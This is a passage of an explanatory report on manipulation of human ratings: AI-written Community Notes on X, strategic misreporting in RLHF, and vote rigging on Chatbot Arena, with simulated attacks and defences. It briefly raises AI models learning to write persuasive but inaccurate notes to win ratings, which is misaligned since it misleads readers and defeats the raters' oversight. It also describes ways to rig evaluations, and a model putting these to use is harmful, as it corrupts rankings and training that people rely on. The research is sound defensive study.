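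AI writers are scored too. A new one must pass automatic checks on its 50 most recent notes before contributors see any of its notes. After that, its daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that end up "helpful" minus the share that end up "not helpful". A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day and 20% allows 500.

In early February 2026, AI wrote about 23% of new helpful notes, according to Indicator, a publication that tracks online deception. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June, a single AI system run by X's own team, the Community Writer, was writing 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of helpful ones. The daily number of helpful notes, human and AI together, rose by 86% in the year after AI began writing notes.

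The Community Writer used only 22% of contributors' ratings, partly because it checks them every minute and can delete a note that looks likely to fail after as few as three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but it also lets a few early raters get a note deleted.

The best comparison of human and AI notes is *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026). Li and Bakker's own AI writer published 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026, and they compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher, so the claim that AI notes did better across the political spectrum depends mostly on neutral and left-leaning raters.

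A smaller share of AI notes than human notes reached "helpful" status (13.1% against 18.0%), but human notes were often written earlier. The typical human note collected 51 ratings and the typical AI note 22. When Li and Bakker kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores (0.21 against 0.18), even though raters could see the AI label. Such a label lowered readers' opinion of fiction in the experiments described earlier, but this study can't show whether it lowered the notes' scores.

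Contributors can rate a note helpful even when it is inaccurate. Li, De and colleagues warned that AI trained to win high ratings may learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes. X's team has since trained a version of its Grok model on what contributors found helpful. This is close to RLHF with volunteers as the raters, so whatever distorts their ratings may also distort the notes the model learns to write.

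### Notes that people and AI write together

X launched Collaborative Notes on 5 February 2026 (Engadget, *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*). When an experienced contributor requests a note, Grok drafts one. Others rate the draft and suggest changes, and Grok decides whether to revise it.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May. The notes improved with revision, but only 1.8% reached "helpful" status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by humans alone.

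A shortage of raters probably explains much of the gap. The median collaborative note attracted 5 raters across all its versions, well short of the roughly ten a note needs, while the median human note attracted 23. Only 41% of those who rated a first version came back to rate the second. The posts may also be harder or less visible, since 76.5% of them had no other kind of note. The raters were also more polarised than usual, which makes agreement across camps less likely. About 5% of their suggestions opposed using AI in Community Notes.

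### Points for matching the result

In September 2022 Twitter introduced Rating Impact, a score for each contributor. According to the company's explanation, quoted by Social Media Today, rating a note before it has a status raises the contributor's score if the rating matches the status the note later reaches, and lowers it if the rating is the opposite. New contributors need a score of at least five before they can write notes.

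A second score affects whether X counts a contributor's ratings in full. According to a 2024 version of Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, this score is essentially the share of a contributor's early ratings that matched the note's final status. X excludes contributors who score below 0.66 from the second round of scoring. Only ratings made before the result is known count, so contributors can't raise their scores by agreeing with past results.

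Like other rewards for agreement, these scores reward the expected answer over the honest one. If Dan finds a note helpful but expects the verdict to be "not helpful", he can expect a better score by saying "not helpful". He also loses nothing by skipping the note, so he has a reason to avoid notes where he expects to be in the minority.

The verdict Dan is trying to match depends on what both camps accept, not on a simple majority. A left-wing contributor who praises every left-wing note will therefore lose points, as X presumably intended.

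Contributors may find it easier to earn a good score by rating AI notes. In Li and Bakker's data, 13.1% of the AI notes ended up "helpful", 1.1% ended up "not helpful", and the rest never got a verdict. So 92% of the AI notes with a verdict were rated helpful, compared with 81% for human notes. On these figures, a contributor who clicked "helpful" on every AI note without reading it would match the verdict about 92% of the time, far above the 66% cut-off. The Community Writer's deletions could make this strategy even safer, because many bad notes disappear before they can get a "not helpful" verdict that would count against the people who praised them. It is unclear whether contributors have noticed this.

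### Did raters start to conform?

Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, looked for signs of conformity in ratings from June 2022 to May 2023. People wrote all the notes in that period, so the study is only indirect evidence about AI-written ones. X doesn't publish raters' estimated leanings, so the researchers reconstructed them week by week with X's open-source code. They then compared the periods before and after 1 October 2022, shortly after Rating Impact arrived:

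| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raters on the majority side | 58.4% | 63.1% |
| Raters on the minority side | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Correlation between shared leaning and rating (1,202 users) | 0.792 | 0.525 |
| Posts whose first note became "helpful", controversial topics | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Posts whose first note became "helpful", other topics | 6.2% | 19.9% |
| Model's squared error in predicting the next week's ratings | 0.093 | 0.163 |

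The correlation measures how well $f_u g_n$, the match between the rater's leaning and the note's, predicts the rating. It fell sharply among 1,202 people who were active both before and after the change. The share of minority-side raters' ratings that went to notes on controversial topics also fell, by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters, with no detectable drop in how much they rated overall. Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that these raters were strategically moving towards the expected result.

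Changes in who was rating could explain part of this, because Twitter was expanding the programme in the same weeks and the 58.4% and 63.1% cover whoever was rating at the time. The correlation doesn't have this problem, since it follows the same people. Alimohammadi and colleagues also compared people who had joined before October with those who joined in the next three months. By January the early group had shifted towards the majority, while the newcomers had barely moved. But the newcomers were earning Rating Impact too, so they aren't a control group. About half of them were on the minority side and stayed there, which is odd if the rule pushes people towards the majority.

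These changes could also come from how the scores are calculated. Each week the algorithm re-estimates every rater's leaning relative to everyone else's, so a rater's leaning can change when new people arrive, even if the rater judges notes as before. The size of the shift depends on the version of X's code. The share of early users on the minority side fell by 6.6 points with the 2022 code and by 3.0 points with the 2025 code. Noisier estimates of raters' leanings would also lower the correlation without any change in behaviour, and the model's predictions did get much worse after October. Alimohammadi and colleagues see the worse predictions as a further sign of strategic rating, but raters who copy an expected result might well become easier to predict.

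The study also has no comparison group of raters unaffected by the new rule. That autumn, Twitter relaxed its definition of a helpful note, began showing notes to all American users and acquired a new owner, Elon Musk, while the United States held midterm elections. The relaxed definition alone could explain why success rose more on uncontroversial topics, if more of those notes had been just short of the threshold. Alimohammadi and colleagues did find an abrupt change at the start of October, when raters' leanings became less clearly divided into two camps. This is evidence against a slow drift, but it doesn't show which of the autumn's changes was responsible.

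Finally, raters may have become less partisan. A contributor who used to praise every note from her own side might have lost points for it and started checking the sources instead. Her leaning would then predict her ratings less well, and X would consider that a success. The retreat from controversial topics is harder to explain this way, since someone who has become fairer has no obvious reason to avoid politics. This retreat is therefore the study's best evidence of strategic behaviour, though it isn't strong. It comes from about 1,000 users, has a p-value of 0.028 and depends on an AI model's topic labels, which matched those of a keyword-based classifier only about 11% of the time.

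X could test these explanations by asking a random sample of contributors for a second, private rating that affects neither the note nor their standing. If the private ratings were much more partisan than the public ones, the public ones would probably be strategic. If the private and public ratings matched, the raters would have changed their minds or at least their standards.

### Weighting raters by consistency

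Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving influence to consistent raters instead of raters who agree with the result. Their method first fits the usual model and measures how far each person's ratings fall from its predictions. It then fits the model again, weighting each rater by $1/\sigma_u^2$, where $\sigma_u^2$ is that rater's average squared error. Someone whose ratings are typically 0.1 away from the prediction gets a weight of 100, and someone who is typically 0.3 away gets about 11. Because the predictions already account for a rater's leaning, a person can always disagree with the majority and still keep a high weight.

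On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this lowered the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28% and the mean error by 6%. Alimohammadi and colleagues also prove that these weights give the most precise estimates of helpfulness if everyone rates honestly. They leave open whether the weights would make people more honest.

Weighting raters by consistency can reward the wrong people, though. A contributor is very easy to predict if they call every note from one side helpful and every note from the other unhelpful, or if they click "helpful" every time, like the paid annotator who always picks the longer answer. A rater whom the model predicts perfectly gets the method's maximum weight of 10,000. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) tested a similar weighting on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US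 election and found that it gave more influence to people with more extreme leanings.

Goyal and colleagues instead multiply the note's helpfulness by a number $\rho_u$ for each rater:

$$r_{un} = \mu + h_u + \rho_u\,i_n + f_u\,g_n.$$

$\rho_u$ is high for raters whose ratings rise and fall with the helpfulness of notes, after allowing for their leaning, and these raters get more influence. It is low for pure partisans and for people who always give the same answer. On widely rated notes, this method matched the current one's accuracy with 26–40% fewer ratings.

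But nobody knows the true helpfulness of a note, so the algorithm estimates it from everyone's ratings. A contributor who wants more influence under this method still gains by predicting how others will rate the note, at least on the part of the judgement that isn't political. Goyal and colleagues say their method weakens simple attacks but doesn't guarantee honesty.

### Raters who want to bury a note

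Some people rate notes to suppress them. In June 2025, Columbia Journalism Review reported that a Telegram channel had asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note on one of its posts. The note had reached "helpful" status within about three hours and lost it about a day later. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the loss, but the reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

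Truong and colleagues ran X's open-source algorithm on simulated ratings, where they knew which notes were really helpful. With realistic numbers of ratings per note, the algorithm failed to publish over 40% of the helpful notes even when every rater was honest. It made more mistakes when raters preferred to rate notes from their own side. A minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted.

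X's main protection is the filter that ignores contributors who often disagree with final verdicts. In the simulations, it removed most hostile raters when they were fairly rare. It stopped working once there were enough of them to shift the verdicts, because it was then comparing them with a consensus they had helped create. Real attackers may be less persistent than the simulated ones, or less evenly spread across notes. X has also added defences, including checks for harassment and for uncertain results.

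A stricter filter would stop more small groups of attackers, but it would also increase the pressure on honest contributors in the minority. The filter discards a contributor who matches 60% of verdicts, whether that person is sabotaging notes or noticing errors that most people miss.

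## People who train an AI and try to shape it

Raters with strong views have more to gain from training an AI than from voting down a note on X, because their ratings may affect how the AI answers everyone, while the vote affects only one note. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. In 2016, users deliberately taught it to make racist, sexist and antisemitic remarks, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Treiman and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary people also change their behaviour when they know an AI will learn from it.

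### Refusing money to teach an AI

They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer, but people often refuse offers below about 30% of the total.

Participants from Prolific played 24 rounds as the responder, with $10 to split in each. An AI made half the offers and other people made the rest. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and Treiman and colleagues classed offers of $3 or less as unfair. Participants received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round. If every amount came up equally often, refusing every unfair offer would have cost a participant about 5 cents on average.

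In the first experiment, about half the participants read that their choices would train an AI that they would face in a later session, where the bonus would rise to 15%. A picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" reminded them in every round. The control group heard nothing about training. The second experiment added a group whose AI would face other participants but never them. The effects below are in standard deviations, estimated from the reported statistical tests:

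| Group | Participants | Extra refusals of unfair offers | Extra refusals of fair offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: training an AI they would face | 110 (control: 103) | 0.36 SD | None detectable |
| Experiment 2: training an AI they would face | 127 (control: 101) | 0.62 SD | 0.47 SD |
| Experiment 2: training an AI only others would face | 107 (control: 101) | 0.69 SD | 0.29 SD |

None of the differences on unfair offers is likely to be due to chance. In the second experiment, participants refused about as often whether they would face the AI themselves or only others would. The extra refusals of fair offers seem to have come from $4 offers. Participants treated low offers from people and from the AI much the same.

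*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with this game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the research, describes a version in which participants read that nobody in the study would ever face the AI they trained. The results were similar.

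The change also outlasted the training. When participants came back two or three days later, the researchers told them their choices would no longer train an AI, but those who had trained one before kept refusing low offers.

### Strategy, principle or a wish to please

Refusing low offers could earn more money overall for someone who will face the AI later. Accepting $2 in a round that counts pays 10 cents. If refusing it taught the AI to offer $5 instead, a round that counted in the later session would pay 75 cents, rather than the 30 cents from a $2 offer. But this doesn't explain why people refused just as often when only others would face the AI. Treiman and colleagues suggest that they may have hoped other participants would do the same for them. That seems less likely in the version where nobody in the study would face the AI.

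*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) sets fairness against self-interest more directly. In three experiments, participants' responses to offers taught an AI how to respond to proposals that they or other people would make in a later session. Accepting low offers would earn participants money immediately and teach the AI to accept low offers later. Participants refused unfair offers anyway, and the researchers conclude that people relied more on intuition than on calculation.

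Participants may instead have wanted to set the AI a good example. This would explain why they gave up money to train an AI that only others would face, but not why they continued when they were no longer training one. Treiman and colleagues attribute that to habit, though some people may have wanted to be consistent with what they did a few days earlier. Kool told WashU that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to refuse unfair offers, and that participants "could just be taking the easy way out." The researchers didn't ask participants about their motives.

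Participants' desire to please the researchers could also have contributed to the effects, because the reminder in every round hinted that the study was about what people teach an AI. The effect persisted when the researchers removed the webcam picture, according to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*. A feeling of being watched is therefore a less likely cause, but participants could still have guessed that the researchers hoped for fairness. The effects were much larger than the 0.13 SD gap that de Quidt and colleagues produced with weak demand messages, and about the size of the 0.6 SD gap from strong ones. The hint could fully explain them only if it worked about as well as an outright request. The researchers could test this by telling some trainers that they expect them to accept more offers than usual.

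These refusals may not have been misreports. The trainers' data would mislead a developer who wants an AI to predict how people bargain, but a developer who wants to know how an AI should bargain might learn more from the trainers than from the control group. Treiman told GovTech that people training a self-driving car might drive more carefully than usual, and that this could make the car more dangerous in a city where drivers often run yellow lights.

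Raters in RLHF are usually asked what an AI should do, so it isn't a problem if a rater thinks harder about fairness. Problems arise when raters want different things and each can get more of what they want by overstating their preference. The ultimatum game doesn't test whether people do this, and the reasons to worry about it are mostly theoretical.

### Five raters and one answer length

Suppose five raters tell a developer how long a chatbot's answers should be. They really want 100, 150, 200, 250 and 600 words, and the developer has to set one length for everyone. It could use the average of their reports or the median, which is the middle report when they are in order:

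| What the raters report | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All five are honest | 260 | 200 |
| The 600-word rater says 2,300 | 600 | 200 |
| The 600-word rater says 0 | 140 | 150 |
| The 100-word rater says 0 | 240 | 200 |

Under averaging, the 600-word rater gets exactly what she wants by asking for 2,300 words. The developer could limit reports to between 0 and 1,000, but other raters can exaggerate too. If all five keep adjusting their reports until nobody can gain by changing, they report 0, 0, 0, 250 and 1,000. The average is then 250, close to the honest 260, but four of the five reports are false, and a developer reading them would think three people wanted no answer at all.

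When the median report sets the length, the 600-word rater gains nothing by asking for more, because her report is already above the middle. She can move the median only by reporting less than 200, which would make the answers even shorter. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the raters who want short answers, and the rater in the middle already has what he wants. Honesty is therefore each rater's best strategy whatever the others report, if everyone has one ideal length and likes other lengths less the further they are from it.

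Raters in RLHF compare answers instead of scoring them, but they can still exaggerate their preferences. For example, a rater who likes long answers can always pick the longer one, even when it is full of padding.

### How one rater can spoil the result

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who care only about how the trained model behaves. It models how much a rater likes an answer as a weighted sum of the answer's features, such as length or formality, and each rater has their own weights. Raters can misreport by comparing answers as if they had different weights.

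Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods for raters with different tastes aren't strategyproof. One tries to maximise the raters' average satisfaction, and the other the satisfaction of the least satisfied rater or group. They prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the average-based method produce a model that is almost worthless to the group.

In the proof, the strategic rater exaggerates how much she values a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose four raters value style X at 1 point each and style Y at nothing, while the fifth values Y at 0.1 points and X at nothing. X is worth 4 points to the group and Y only 0.1. But answers in style Y happen to contain emoji, which none of the five raters cares about. If the fifth rater makes her comparisons as though emoji were worth 5 points to her, Y appears to be worth 5.1 points, and the developer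 trains the model to write in style Y. The other four raters honestly show no interest in emoji, so their comparisons don't offset hers.

This is a worst case, and the proof doesn't show how often an irrelevant feature would be so convenient. A rater would also have to know roughly what the other raters want and which features occur together.

### The cost of ruling out all manipulation

A developer might prefer a method under which no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any such method with $k$ raters will in some cases achieve at most $1/k$ of the best possible total satisfaction, however many comparisons the developer collects. That is at most 20% with five raters and 1% with a hundred.

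The proof works roughly like this:

1. Treat training as an election in which the possible answers are the candidates and the raters are the voters. A strategyproof training method then gives a strategyproof voting rule.
2. Apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s. If voters may rank the candidates in any order, a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two candidates.
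3. Find a case in which each of these rules does badly.

Suppose the rule always follows Ana. She values answer A at 1 point and answer B at 0.99, while four other raters value A at 0 and B at 1. The rule chooses A, which has a total value of 1 point, over B, which has 4.99. As Ana's preference for A gets smaller, the ratio of A's total to B's approaches one fifth. If the rule can only choose between two particular answers, it does badly when everybody dislikes both and loves a third.

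Drawing a rater at random and following her choice is also strategyproof, but it too can choose badly. Suppose each of five raters has a favourite answer worth 1 point to that rater and nothing to the others, and all five value a compromise answer at 0.99. The draw always selects somebody's favourite, for a total of 1 point, when the compromise would give 4.95.

The median avoids this problem in the answer-length example because the raters' possible preferences are limited. Someone who wants 100 words won't prefer 600 words to 200. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies only when voters might rank the options in any order.

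### A median for every feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the median to answers with many features. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons.
2. Work out the range of weights that would also fit those comparisons reasonably well.
3. Take the median weight across raters for each feature. Since the weights are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians.
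4. Score each possible model using the medians in that range that are least favourable to it, and choose the model with the highest score.

In the emoji example, the raters' apparent weights on emoji are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5. The fifth rater's exaggeration raises the average to 1 but leaves the median at 0.

The method needs strong assumptions. Raters' tastes must be weighted sums of features that the developer knows. The developer must also be able to adjust each feature without affecting the others, which is often impossible. For example, a chatbot can't make its answers much shorter and keep all the detail. When features are linked, a rater who wants more detail might gain by lying about length.

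Even when the assumptions hold, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in estimating the weights leave some room to gain by lying. The possible gain is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater. Collecting four times as many comparisons from each rater halves the possible gain, as long as each rater's comparisons cover the whole range of ways the model might behave.

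The developer also wants a model that comes close to the best average satisfaction. Leaving out some smaller terms, the method falls short of that by at most

$$C_1\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + C_2\,k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $C_1$ is a constant and $C_2$ depends on how well the comparisons cover the best model's behaviour. Adding raters makes the left-hand term smaller but the right-hand term larger. To stop the right-hand term growing when the number of raters doubles, each rater has to make four times as many comparisons, or eight times as many in total.

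The left-hand term shrinks because the median of many raters' weights gets close to their average. This assumption is reasonable if tastes are spread evenly around the middle. But if most raters don't care about a feature and a few care a lot, the median weight stays at zero no matter how many raters the developer recruits.

### Voting on one question at a time

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that raters can manipulate standard RLHF by overstating their preferences, and explains why this works. If the training questions resemble the ones users will ask, standard RLHF satisfies and disappoints people as much, on average, as a model that answers each question by copying the choice of a random rater.

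Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater who likes answer X one point more than answer Y picks X 73% of the time. If she acts as though the gap were two points, she picks X 88% of the time. When she is one of five equally weighted raters, this raises the random-rater model's chance of giving answer X by 3 percentage points. She can always gain a little by exaggerating more, so there is no best amount of exaggeration for her.

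Whether she is lying depends on why she sometimes picks Y. Always picking X hides a weak preference if that is why her choices vary, but it is just better rating if she picks Y only through carelessness. Kleine Buening and colleagues try to separate these cases by defining misreporting as rating from a false set of weights, not as correcting individual answers. A developer who sees only the clicks can't tell which case applies.

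*Algorithmic Impact* proposes letting raters vote separately on each question the model might face. Each rater casts one vote, for answer X or answer Y, however strongly she feels. The developer can use any rule under which an extra vote never hurts an answer and a unanimous vote always wins. Simple majority qualifies, and so does giving each answer in proportion to its share of the votes. The paper proves that all such rules are strategyproof if the raters' tastes are weighted sums of features. A rater who votes against her real preference on a question can only make the answer she dislikes more likely, and she can't gain on any other question by doing so.

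Raters can't vote on every question that users might ask, so the developer would have to estimate each rater's preferences from a sample of comparisons and predict the votes. The paper shows that a single model can reproduce the effects of the vote-share rule, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes. But its proofs assume that raters report their preferences directly, and don't account for errors in estimating those preferences. They also assume that the developer knows how often each question will come up.

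### What a vote leaves out

Suppose a chatbot can add allergy warnings to its recipes. Four raters prefer recipes without them, by half a point each. The fifth has a severe allergy and prefers the warnings by 10 points. Including the warnings is better for the group by 8 points in total.

| Method | Support for the warnings |
|---|---|
| One vote per rater | 20% |
| Repeated comparisons, all honest | 50.2% |
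| Repeated comparisons, with the four always choosing no warning | 20% |

If the raters compare many such recipes honestly, the four who hardly care still choose the version with warnings about 38% of the time. The fifth rater chooses it almost every time, so the warnings narrowly win. Her strong preference decides the result only because the others sometimes choose the warnings too. If those four exaggerate by always choosing their favourite, the version without warnings wins as easily as it would in a vote. Voting prevents this kind of exaggeration by discarding the information about strength of preference that honest raters would have given.

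*Algorithmic Impact* proves that copying a random rater can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the highest possible total satisfaction. This happens when a few people care a lot about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite.

The loss was much smaller with real preferences. The researchers used data on how people would allocate kidneys, distribute donated food, decide whom to save in trolley problems, and choose between chatbot answers. In all four cases, the strategyproof method lost only a limited part of the best possible total satisfaction, and it lost less where raters agreed more. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about what mattered but differed in how strongly they felt.

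Some of the 2,387 annotators in the chatbot data would have been better off with a model that chose between answers at random. This was true whether the model was trained with the strategyproof method, with standard RLHF or even to maximise total satisfaction. A developer could require that no rater's satisfaction fall below some minimum, but this would lower the average. The paper shows that this requirement amounts to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. A rater could then gain by claiming to be worse off than they are.

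### Charging raters for their influence

Payments can let raters say how strongly they feel without rewarding exaggeration. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several payment rules proposed for RLHF, which often extend the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. Under VCG, participants state what each outcome is worth to them, the outcome with the highest total wins, and each participant pays for any loss their report causes the others. A simple example is a second-price auction, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid.

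Suppose the points in the allergy example are dollars. Including the warnings wins by $10 to $2. Without the fifth rater, the other four would have left the warnings out and been $2 better off in total, so she pays $2 for an outcome worth $10 to her. The others pay nothing.

Now suppose one of the four people says that leaving out the warnings is worth $9 to him. Leaving them out then wins by $10.50 to $10. Without his report, the warnings would have won by $10 to $1.50, so he has cost the others $8.50 and must pay that much. Since leaving out the warnings is really worth only 50 cents to him, he loses $8 by exaggerating.

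VCG doesn't protect against raters who work together. If two of the four each claim $20, either claim is enough to win on its own, so removing one wouldn't change the outcome, and both raters get their way without paying. One person with two accounts could do the same. The mechanism also gives more influence to people who can afford to pay more, which is hard to defend when the ratings decide how a public chatbot talks about politics.

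Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider them impractical in many real settings. A contractor paid to rate answers is unlikely to agree to be charged for having strong opinions. One of the proposals they cite applies to online advertising, where companies already expect to pay for influence.

### Would real raters stop exaggerating?

The results on the median and on voting show what raters should do, but not whether they would do it. Even in the tests on real preferences, nobody had a chance to manipulate the result, because the researchers only calculated how each method would have treated the data.

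An experiment could give each participant an ideal answer length and pay them more the closer the final length came to it. The final length would be the average of the participants' reports in some groups and the median in others. Because the researchers had chosen everyone's ideal, they would know who was exaggerating and by how much. Some people would probably exaggerate even under the median, just as many participants in a study by Danz and colleagues misreported under a payment rule designed to reward honesty. A clear explanation of why exaggerating doesn't help might greatly reduce it, and the experiment could test that too.

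A strategyproof rule removes the reward for misreporting, but it may not influence people who aren't seeking a reward, as the participants in Treiman's 2025 experiments apparently weren't. Raters who exaggerate out of principle or habit might also continue when they have nothing to gain. Using the median would still limit how much they distort the result, whatever their motive.

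## Chatbot Arena: open voting with interested voters

A median limits one rater's influence only if each report comes from a different person. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models using votes from anyone who visits its website. One visitor can vote many times, and some people make money if a particular model wins.

### How the site works

A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, and visitors can vote as often as they like. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which RLHF also uses.

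The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in April 2025, according to The Next Web (2026). It changed its name from LMArena to Arena in 2026. By June it had collected 82 million votes and had over 10 million visitors a month, according to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*. In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. Arena makes its money by selling evaluations to AI companies. In January, LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with, and it ranks models from all three.

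Arena's October 2026 rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require a model to be publicly available and have at least 1,000 votes before it joins the ranking.

### Who gains from a dishonest vote

A high rank is good advertising, so developers and their investors gain from votes for their own models and against rivals. Fans may simply want their favourite company to win.

Bettors have a more direct interest. Polymarket Explorer reports that Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, has used Arena's ranking to settle bets on which company has the best AI model. It also reports that in June 2026, people traded $1.83 million on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of the month, and $189,000 on whether one model's first Arena score would reach 1540. Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* describes a trader who made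 $10,000 in a few hours in August 2025 because other bettors had misread a ranking site. That trader only read the rankings, but someone with a similar bet could profit by changing them.

Most visitors probably have no stake in the result, but they also have little reason to vote carefully. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, point out that people come for free access to the models. Visitors already have their answers when they vote, the site reveals the models' names whichever way they vote, and one vote among millions hardly affects the rankings.

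Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of careless voting by replacing 10% of about 55,000 Arena votes with random ones. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places, one fell five and one didn't move. Nobody knows how many real votes are careless, and careless votes are hard to spot because careful voters also disagree. When Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students clear instructions and unlimited time to judge answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve education, the students still agreed very little.

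### How few votes separate two models

Arena converts the Bradley-Terry scores to a scale like the one for chess ratings, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. A model that leads another by 100 points wins 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 5 points wins 50.7%.

Suppose B trails A by 5 points. Each model has $n$ honest votes and has won half its battles against opponents about as strong as itself. To catch up, B must raise its share of wins to $p = 50.7\%$. If the other scores stay fixed, this takes

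$$k = \frac{n\,(p-\tfrac12)}{1-p}$$

false wins:

| Honest votes per model | 95% margin of error on A's lead | False wins B needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±30 points | 15 |
| 10,000 | ±10 points | 146 |
| 100,000 | ±3 points | 1,460 |

With 10,000 votes each, 146 false votes would erase A's lead, but the honest votes hadn't shown that A was better. With 100,000 each, the lead is probably real, and erasing it would take ten times as many false votes.

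Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change first place. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. The second-placed version had lost both votes, to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. The ranking formula gives such upsets more influence than ordinary losses because they are unexpected. Both votes may still have been honest.

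This is a worst case, since Huang and colleagues searched for the most influential votes. Close rankings in other fields are fragile too. In their NBA data, removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team. MT-bench, in which experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions, was much sturdier. Its top model changed only after 92 of 3,355 judgements were removed. Huang and colleagues think the experts and the questions probably explain this. But MT-bench covers only six models, and its ranking was also fairly sturdy when an AI did the judging, with 40 of 2,400 judgements removed before the top model changed. Larger gaps between the models could explain part of the difference.

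### When voters can tell who wrote an answer

Hiding model names is Arena's main protection against biased voting, but it fails if a voter can work out which model wrote an answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study by researchers at Google and several universities who worked with Arena's developers, found that an attacker could recognise a chosen model more than 95% of the time. A developer can recognise its own model even more easily.

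The researchers then simulated attackers who voted only when they thought they had spotted their target:

| Change in rank | False votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| The lowest-ranked model from 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attackers needed so many prompts because the site chooses the models for each battle and rarely picked their target. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers can do better by voting in every battle, not only those with their target. Arena estimates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can change the target's rank.

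Min and colleagues ran their simulations on about 1.7 million past votes across 129 models. In these simulations, hundreds of added votes could improve a model's rank. With 20,000 added votes, attackers who voted in every battle raised their targets by about ten places on average, compared with four for attackers who voted only when the target appeared. Adding 100,000 ordinary votes from other users at the same time reduced the gain by only about one place. However, the targets weren't leading models, and in several tests the target started 92nd.

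Both studies used simulations to avoid corrupting the real ranking. When the Google study came out in January 2025, Arena knew of no real attempt to manipulate it. Zhao and colleagues tested the live site in October 2024. Their program got past the bot checks and submitted 100 prompts and votes, always voting "tie" to limit the effect on the ranking.

Honest voters can also be biased towards a company without knowing which models they are judging. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary chats into battles between two unnamed models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these battles favoured models from the same company as the one they had just been using. This could be because those models' answers fitted the earlier conversation better. Voters also favoured the answer on the left. Arena now corrects the scores for both biases.

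### How well the defences worked

Min and colleagues tested three defences, and the Google study tested or costed several others:

| Defence | Effect on attackers | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend people who repeat the same vote many times | Removed 80% of the gain from one simple attack | Doesn't catch attackers who vary their votes |
| Look for people whose votes differ from most users' | Caught crude attacks | Detection of one attack fell to 20% when the attacker mixed in some normal votes |
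| Discard surprising results | Cut the gain from 9 or 10 places to 6 or 7 | Also discards honest upsets |
| Publish slightly inaccurate scores | Exposed attackers who copied the public ranking to look normal | Gives everyone a less accurate ranking |
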